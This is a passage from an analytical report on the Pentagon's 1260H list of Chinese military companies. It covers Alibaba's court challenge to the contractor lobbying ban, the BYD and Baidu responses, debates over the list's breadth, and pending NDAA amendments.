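The other likely reason is that Alibaba would have had trouble showing urgent commercial harm. *Alibaba sues the Pentagon* (Cabili, 2026) reports that the company says it has already lost business partners because of the label. The Next Web's *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list* (2026) reports that Alibaba also complained about its access to American capital. But Chelsey Tam, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, described Alibaba's business in the United States as negligible. Alibaba may well have lost some partners there,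 but it would struggle to show that losing them seriously damaged a company of its size.

Courts usually treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as harm that money can't repair, so Alibaba could argue that its challenge to the lobbying ban was urgent without evidence of canceled orders.

### How the lobbying ban works

Congress enacted the lobbying ban in Section 851 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, now 10 U.S.C. 4663, and it took effect on 30 June 2026. The law firm Covington (2025) described it as a short provision buried in a 794-page bill. The ban added a new penalty for being listed, and the same law made firms like Alibaba easier to list by widening the definition of a Chinese military company.

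Lobbying for Alibaba or Baidu remains legal under the ban. However, the Pentagon may not sign a contract with a company if that company, its parent or its subsidiary has a contract with anyone who lobbies for a listed firm. A lobbying firm that keeps Baidu as a client can therefore make its American clients ineligible for new Pentagon contracts.

According to Skadden (2026), another law firm, a contractor breaks the rule by hiring the lobbying firm for any purpose, even work unrelated to lobbying or defense. Many large Washington law firms also lobby, so hiring one for a patent case could be a violation.

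"Lobbying" is also defined broadly. The ban uses the definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the law under which lobbyists register, which includes research and planning for contacts with officials. The ban also covers people who do too little of this work to have to register, so a contractor can't rely on the public register to find out whether a consultant works for a listed company and has to ask.

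According to Skadden, a contractor is safe if it makes "reasonable inquiries" and concludes that its consultants do not lobby for listed companies. The Secretary of Defense can also waive the ban, but must notify Congress.

The table shows how the rule would apply to an American company that makes radios for the army and wants a new contract. It assumes the Pentagon has granted no waiver.

| The radio maker's situation | Can the Pentagon sign? |
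|---|---|
| Its lobbying firm also lobbies for Baidu | No |
| It hired that firm only to train its staff | No |
| Only its parent company uses the firm | No |
| It made reasonable inquiries and concluded that the firm had no listed clients | Yes |
| The firm lobbies for Alibaba, but for no other listed company | Yes, while the October injunction lasts |
| The firm lobbies for a BYD subsidiary that is not itself named on the list | Unclear |

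The Pentagon wrote the ban into its contracting rules on 29 June, one day before it took effect. The new rule gives very little guidance, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *DFARS Class Deviation Implements Prohibition on Contracting with Lobbyists* (2026). Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* reported that defense contractors were struggling with the broad definition of lobbying and with how the Pentagon would apply the law.

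In June, Republican Representatives John Moolenaar and Elise Stefanik wrote to Hegseth asking that the ban also cover lobbyists for the American subsidiaries of listed companies. They argued that anyone who represents such a subsidiary inherently advances the interests of the Chinese parent, according to ClearanceJobs, a jobs and news site for people with security clearances. Their concern is reasonable, since a listed company could otherwise avoid the ban by hiring lobbyists through an American subsidiary. Their request would also extend the ban to companies that the Pentagon has not named.

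### The lobbyists leave

Alibaba argued in court that no established lobbying firm would give up access to the tens of thousands of companies that sell to the Pentagon just to represent Alibaba.

The lobbying firms began leaving before the ban took effect. Alibaba wrote in its 23 June complaint that advocates who had represented it for years had said they could no longer do so. Soon afterwards, it told the court that all of its more than two dozen registered lobbyists had withdrawn their registrations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). The Next Web's *Judge grants Alibaba a reprieve from the lobbying ban* reports that five lobbying firms dropped Alibaba and four dropped Tencent.

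Baptista and Chen, however, quote an unnamed source with direct knowledge of the matter who said that Alibaba had fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists. The two accounts give roughly the same numbers but differ on who ended the relationship. Alibaba's version is more believable because the company gave it to a court, the lobbying firms had an obvious reason to leave, and Alibaba had nothing to gain by firing people it was about to ask a judge to let it keep.

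### The temporary order in July

Alibaba asked for a temporary restraining order on 30 June, the day the ban took effect. District Judge Eumi K. Lee held a conference two days later and told the two sides to try to agree on interim measures. If they couldn't, she would hear arguments on 14 July.

The two sides agreed within a day. On Sunday 5 July, Lee approved a deal under which the Pentagon would not treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for the purposes of the lobbying ban. The deal was to last until she ruled on Alibaba's motion or until 60 days after a hearing on it, whichever came first.

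The Pentagon had agreed to the terms of this order, though much of the news coverage described it as a judge telling the Pentagon to back down. The Pentagon told the court that the ban "fully complies with the US Constitution" and that a pause would give the court time to assess the question, The Straits Times reports. Lee had not yet decided any of the legal questions.

An Alibaba spokesperson said the company would now have "proper channels" for communicating its views, according to *Alibaba wins reprieve on US lobbying after Pentagon blacklisted companies* (Cao, 2026), an article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post. But a lobbying firm had little reason to return for what might be only a few months. If Lee had then ruled for the Pentagon, the firm would have had to drop Alibaba again or put its other clients' contracts at risk.

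### The October injunction

Lee heard arguments for just over an hour on 27 August. She granted a preliminary injunction 60 days later, on 26 October, the day the July arrangement would have expired.

The injunction bars the government from denying a company Pentagon contracts because the company, its parent or its subsidiary does business with a firm that lobbies for Alibaba. A company that makes missiles for the Pentagon can therefore use the same lobbying firm as Alibaba.

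The order protects only relationships involving Alibaba. It does not help Tencent's former lobbyists, and a firm that represents both Alibaba and Baidu is still subject to the ban because of its work for Baidu. This limits what Alibaba gains in practice, since a lobbying firm that specializes in Chinese technology companies may have several listed clients.

Alibaba remains on the 1260H list. Lee will decide separately whether the Pentagon must remove it, according to *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026), a Dow Jones report carried by Morningstar. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) opens by saying that Alibaba won a ruling "in its challenge to a Department of Defense blacklist", which is correct but could suggest that a judge had rejected the listing.

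The injunction also isn't evidence for or against Alibaba's ties to the Chinese state or its army. It concerns whether Congress may penalize contractors for sharing a lobbyist with a listed company, and Lee could find that ban unconstitutional even if everything in the Pentagon's entry for Alibaba were true.

Tam called the ruling "a symbolic and procedural win" for Alibaba and expected little financial effect from either the ban or the order. She thought the listing itself mattered more because it may put off American institutional investors and business partners. She seems right about Alibaba's earnings, but she may underrate the value of lobbyists, whom a company would normally hire to argue against further restrictions, such as a ban on trading its shares.

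The government normally has 60 days to appeal a preliminary injunction, so its deadline falls in late December 2026. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco.

### The free-speech argument

Alibaba argues that the ban violates its freedom of speech. It told the court that it was losing "its voice across the whole of its dealings with the federal government", including on legislation and regulation. The First Amendment protects the rights to speak and to petition the government, and large companies usually do both through hired lobbyists.

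The Reuters and Dow Jones reports describe what Lee ordered but not her reasoning. A federal judge in California can grant a preliminary injunction if a company is likely to win, or if it raises serious questions and would suffer much more without the order than the government would with it. Lee must have taken Alibaba's argument seriously under either test, but she has not made a final ruling that the ban is unconstitutional.

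The government can argue that the ban doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Alibaba can still write to Congress, send its own employees to meetings or hire a lobbying firm with no defense clients. The Pentagon is also a customer, and customers can usually choose their suppliers. It has a plausible reason to be selective, because a consultant who works for both a missile maker and a Chinese military company might pass on sensitive information.

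But the government can't use contracts to punish speech. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in a Kansas trash hauler's case that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work for criticizing officials. The lobbying ban is less direct, since the contractor loses work because of what its consultant says for another client. The government can therefore more easily deny that it is punishing anyone's speech, but it will find it harder to explain why the contractor should be penalized.

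The ban's breadth is probably its weakest point. If Congress was worried about leaks, it could have covered only consultants who work on defense matters. It didn't need to cover a firm that trains a contractor's staff and also lobbies for Alibaba on tariffs.

National security gives the government a stronger argument. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful methods, and largely deferred to the government's view of the danger. But helping a terrorist group is a crime, while Americans may buy from Alibaba, work for it and own its shares. It is hard to see why speaking to Congress on its behalf should be more dangerous than those activities.

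Being a foreign company could also weaken Alibaba's First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and Alibaba Group has its headquarters in Hangzhou. Its American subsidiary may have joined the lawsuit partly for this reason, since an American company has free-speech rights even if a foreign company owns it.

### The BYD subsidiaries' lawsuit

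BYD was the most combative of the three companies in public. Stella Li, a top BYD executive, threatened to use every legal "weapon" against the listing, according to Electrek (2026), an electric-car news site. BYD has done less so far. Its two subsidiaries sued the Pentagon over the lobbying ban, arguing that it violates BYD's First Amendment rights. Nothing in the Reuters report indicates that they also asked a court to take BYD off the list.

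BYD's own statements may help to explain this. On 9 June it told investors that the listing would not affect its normal business or its dealings with anyone except the Pentagon. It also said that the purchasing restrictions would not affect the company, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency. The government's lawyers could quote these assurances if BYD later told a judge that the listing was doing it urgent commercial harm. They are less of a problem in a case about lobbying, where the alleged harm is to speech.

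Suing through subsidiaries could help BYD if they are American companies, because they could claim free-speech rights of their own, whereas BYD itself is based in Shenzhen. The subsidiaries might also argue that the ban doesn't cover their lobbyists, because the Pentagon didn't name any BYD subsidiaries in June. Moolenaar and Stefanik had asked the Pentagon to prevent that argument.

Lee's order in Alibaba's case does not protect BYD, but it should help the subsidiaries' lawsuit, which raises the same constitutional objection to the same law. Another district judge wouldn't have to follow Lee's ruling but would probably consider it closely. The Pentagon could also agree to suspend the ban for BYD while the case continues, as it did for Alibaba in July.

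### Baidu

Baidu has protested as firmly as Alibaba and BYD. The day after the announcement, The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026) reported that companies on the list were threatening legal action. Baidu may still sue, since companies generally have six years to challenge a federal agency's decision in court.

It could also have asked the Pentagon to reconsider without outsiders knowing, because neither side has to announce such a request.

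Waiting has some advantages for Baidu. Alibaba is already paying for a lawsuit that challenges the reasons the Pentagon published for listing both companies. If Lee ruled that an "indirect" affiliation with SASAC doesn't count under the law, Baidu could use her reasoning in a lawsuit of its own. A ruling that the Pentagon got its facts about Alibaba wrong would help Baidu much less.

While it waits, Baidu gets no protection from Alibaba's injunction. A Washington lobbying firm with defense contractors among its clients can now work for Alibaba without endangering those clients' Pentagon contracts, but it can't do the same for Baidu.

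## Is the list too broad, too weak, or useful as it stands?

Supporters of the 1260H list say the United States can't wait for proof that a Chinese company has sold something to the PLA. Critics say the legal definition is so loose that buyers can learn little about military risk from the label. The complaints about breadth and weakness are connected, because a loose definition does limited harm when the main penalty is losing Pentagon contracts but more harm with each penalty Congress adds.

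### The case for an early warning

FDD, a Washington research institute, bases its case on Beijing's stated plans. In its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, China aims to merge high-tech manufacturing with "new-type combat capabilities". Six months earlier, the PLA had shown tanks with laser sensors and robotic "wolves" that can act autonomously. Much of the technology in such weapons also has civilian uses. On this view, a company's skills and its exposure to state pressure matter more than its past military sales, because American customers and investors may already have paid for the technology by the time a contract becomes public.

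FDD calls a listing "a warning signal, not a solution" and worries that Beijing and investors will read restraint as permission. It recommends three further steps:

- considering companies such as RoboSense for the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which would bring more limits on government purchases;
- investigating whether companies such as Unitree belong on the Commerce Department's Entity List;
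- advising index providers such as MSCI and S&P on the risks of including listed companies.

The last step could matter most to Alibaba. Index funds hold the shares in the index they follow, so if MSCI dropped the company, funds around the world would have to sell its shares even if no law required it.

Representative John Moolenaar wants to go further than the list. In a statement from the House Select Committee on China, he called on exchanges to delist these companies immediately and on American businesses to stop dealing with them. Although basketball has no obvious connection to military supply, he has also pressed the owner of Washington's professional basketball team to end its partnership with Alibaba.

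Moolenaar said the listed companies "are working with the Chinese military against our national interests". The Pentagon doesn't claim that much in its published reasons for listing Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which is why some people argue that a warning should come before proof.

The best reply to both is that military-civil fusion describes China's whole economy, not particular companies. If Beijing can call on any capable firm, an unlisted competitor with the same skills is just as risky as Alibaba. Congress could instead restrict products that would be dangerous whichever Chinese company made them. For example, the House version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 has sections against buying humanoid robots from foreign adversaries and against driving internet-connected cars from certain foreign companies on Pentagon property (Bill Sponsor, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year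 2027*, 2026).

Product bans have a weakness too, because Congress has to foresee each dangerous product, while a company list also covers whatever the company sells next.

### The case that the label covers too much

Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, had an interest in calling the definition too broad, but CSET researchers, who had no client in the dispute, had already criticized its wording in 2021.

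China's foreign ministry made a broader complaint, calling the list discriminatory, according to Reuters' *US adds top Chinese tech firms to military list* (2026). In Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said the list's standards were highly arbitrary and had no substantial facts behind them. Zhou's claim is too sweeping, since an appeals court accepted most of the Pentagon's reasoning about DJI.

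In the same article, the trade scholar Li Yong argues that companies' success in getting off the list proves the whole mechanism is a farce. Global Times gives Xiaomi and AMEC, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, as examples. Xiaomi won in court under the older law, and the Pentagon removed AMEC before a court had ruled on its case. These removals suggest that the Pentagon's case files were weak, but a company can belong on the list even if the file on it is weak.

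The definition could describe most large Chinese technology companies, as the critics say, but the Pentagon hasn't listed most of them. Xiaomi and Geely, for example, are not on the June list. Xiaomi makes phones and cars and, like BYD, deals with MIIT as a regulator. Lawmakers accuse Geely of supplying cars to the PLA, and it controls Volvo Cars, which has a factory in South Carolina.

The Pentagon may require more than routine dealings with a ministry before it lists a company, or it may be choosing among many eligible companies. Its published reasons don't show which, so an American buyer can't assume that an unlisted carmaker has fewer military ties than BYD.

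The broad definition also makes the list a weaker deterrent. A Chinese company has a reason to turn down PLA contracts if doing so keeps it off the list. But if an affiliation with MIIT is enough to get a company listed, turning them down may gain it nothing, and BYD can't cut its ties with MIIT because the ministry approves its cars.

Supporters can answer that the list is meant to inform Americans, not to change how Chinese companies behave. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, expects it to keep serving as a "risk advisory" for American universities, businesses and civil society groups. This is the best argument for keeping the list as it is. A university planning a battery laboratory with BYD has good reason to ask who else will use the results, and a two-sentence entry is enough to prompt that question, though it doesn't contain enough information to answer it.

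Acting on the label alone would also hurt some American businesses. Alibaba says it is "the principal gateway to the Chinese market" for many of them. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but American brands do sell to Chinese shoppers through its sites. A cosmetics maker that left because of the listing would lose customers without depriving the PLA of anything.

### Why isn't DeepSeek on the list?

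DeepSeek is the most striking omission from the June list. FDD notes that the PLA has run the company's AI in its military hospital network, and Reuters found that far more PLA tenders mentioned DeepSeek than Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2026, two House committee chairmen announced an investigation into the security risks of Chinese AI models, naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Of the four, only Alibaba is on the 1260H list.

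The Pentagon has not explained why it left DeepSeek off the list, but there are two possible reasons under the law. DeepSeek offers Americans an app and free models, which may not count as operating in the United States. And a military hospital's download of a free model doesn't by itself give the company a qualifying tie to the Chinese state.

DeepSeek is not on the 1260H list, even though Congress has banned its AI by name from Pentagon work. Alibaba is on the list but faces no such explicit ban. Anyone who used the list to choose a safe Chinese model would therefore prefer DeepSeek to Alibaba's Qwen, which makes no sense as a judgment about military use.

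The same limitation applies to the PLA's smaller suppliers. Most of the private companies that CSET found selling AI to the PLA were small. Many probably do no business in America, so the Pentagon can't list them, however many PLA contracts they win.

### How the Entity List differs

The purchasing bans tied to the 1260H list restrict what the Pentagon can buy from a listed company, whereas the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what a foreign company can get from the United States.

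| | 1260H list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Pentagon | A committee that includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments |
| Who can be on it | Chinese military companies with US operations | Foreign companies, institutions and people, with or without US operations |
| Main test | A tie to a named Chinese state body, or contributor status | Specific facts suggesting activity, or a risk of it, against US security or foreign policy |
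| Main effect | Bans on Pentagon purchases | Exporters need a license, which the government often refuses |

The Entity List can hurt a company much more, as Huawei's case shows. After the Commerce Department added Huawei in 2019 and later tightened the rules, the company lost access to Google's phone services and to the most advanced chips. Its revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, partly because the restrictions had led it to sell its Honor phone brand.

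The Commerce Department would need a different case against Alibaba from the one the Pentagon has published, because an indirect affiliation with SASAC doesn't show that a company has acted against American interests. Proof that Alibaba had helped the PLA against US targets, as the White House memo alleged, would clearly show that.

A company on the Entity List also has less chance of winning in court. Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, which WuXi AppTec used to challenge its 1260H listing. If the government moved companies from the 1260H list to the Entity List without new evidence, it would impose the harsher penalty based on the looser test. FDD avoids this problem by proposing an investigation into whether companies such as Unitree meet the Entity List's standard.

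### What earlier listings achieved

Earlier listings had little visible effect on the sales of China's largest companies. Tencent's shares fell about 7% in Hong Kong the day after the Pentagon listed it in January 2025, but its revenue grew by more than 10% in each of the next three quarters. The battery maker CATL, listed at the same time, raised more than $4 billion in a Hong Kong share sale that May. JPMorgan and Bank of America helped run the sale, although Moolenaar had urged both banks to withdraw. CATL didn't offer the shares to investors inside the United States, so its political troubles may have reduced demand for them.

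DJI said it was still the market leader after years on the list. The FCC's December 2025 decision to stop approving new models of foreign-made drones, including DJI's, probably threatens the company's American business more than the listing does.

These cases are weak evidence of how the list works now, because they mostly predate the ban on Pentagon contracts. More recent evidence suggests that the label hurts most when Congress has attached a penalty that affects a company's customers or partners. WuXi AppTec lost customers because of the BIOSECURE Act, and Alibaba lost its lobbyists because of the lobbying ban.

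There is even less evidence that a listing changes a company's ties to the Chinese state. Xiaomi and WuXi AppTec got off their lists through the courts, and the ten companies that the Pentagon removed in June had no US operations. None of these removals followed a company's decision to stop working with the PLA or a ministry.

### Should the list trigger an investment ban?

FDD complains that ordinary investors still hold shares of companies on the list in their portfolios. In 2025, Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott had already asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to start delisting Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies, according to ANI (2025).

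Congress has so far preferred to limit investment by type of technology. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, it wrote into law the existing limits on American investment in China and modestly expanded them (Covington, 2025). The government must block certain deals with Chinese companies and be told about others. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would include biotechnology in the proposed rules, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026).

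These limits mainly target private deals, such as funding a start-up that builds AI systems or advanced chips. The existing rule generally exempts publicly traded shares, so it doesn't stop a pension fund from buying Alibaba stock in New York.

Scott has proposed a more direct approach, a bill that would require the government to put certain foreign companies on the Treasury's NS-CMIC list, which bars Americans from trading their shares. He introduced it on 20 May 2026, and the Senate sent it to the banking committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Its likely targets are the 1260H companies, because the bill amends the act that ordered a report on whether they qualify for the NS-CMIC list.

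A trading ban would answer the complaint that the list is weak, but it would make such a broad definition much harder to defend. American shareholders could lose money because of an affiliation the Pentagon hasn't described. Heavier penalties also strengthen a company's claim to a fair process, since the appeals court in Hesai's case relied on the contracts and grants the company could no longer seek.

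### What Congress may change

The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 is the most likely way for Congress to change the list soon. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July 2026, eight days after a vote to open debate on the Senate bill failed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) noted that the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions in early October.

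Two amendments in the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #1* (2026) concern the list. Representative Pat Harrigan's amendment would extend the reporting requirement from 2030 to 2035. Representative Elise Stefanik's would define several loose terms and require the Pentagon to write regulations. The bill the committee sent to the full House has two sections whose titles match these proposals.

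Stefanik's definitions would make the law clearer but also broader. A "formal association" with a named state body would include joint ventures, partnerships and research collaborations. An "informal association" with one would include "participation in exhibitions, competitions, demonstrations, or other temporary activities."

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is among the hosts of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where most of China's leading AI companies exhibit. Tesla has exhibited there too. Under Stefanik's amendment, the Pentagon could call a stand at the conference an informal association with the ministry. The amendment would leave the word "close" in the law, so a company could still argue that a few days at a trade fair don't create a close association, but that would be harder because the definition mentions exhibitions by name.

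The amendment would also remove the minimum frequency for revising the list and leave the timing of changes to the secretary's judgment. The Pentagon could then correct a mistake or add a company between yearly reports, but it might also delay an awkward update more easily.

The Senate committee's version would change the penalties. Section 811 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would gather the Pentagon's restrictions on buying from China and three other countries into one chapter of US law, keeping the current exception for components. It would also bar Pentagon contracts with any business that uses a listed company's goods or services as a "substantial or essential component of any system", and that ban would apply to subcontractors too.

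Under the current law, a defense contractor can run its civilian online shop on Alibaba Cloud. Section 811 might require the Pentagon to stop signing contracts with a contractor that does so. The contractor could argue that the rule covers only systems used for Pentagon work, because a neighboring clause on telecommunications equipment expressly covers other uses and this one doesn't. Many contractors would probably drop Alibaba rather than test that argument, so Alibaba could lose more American business from the change than it has from the June listing.
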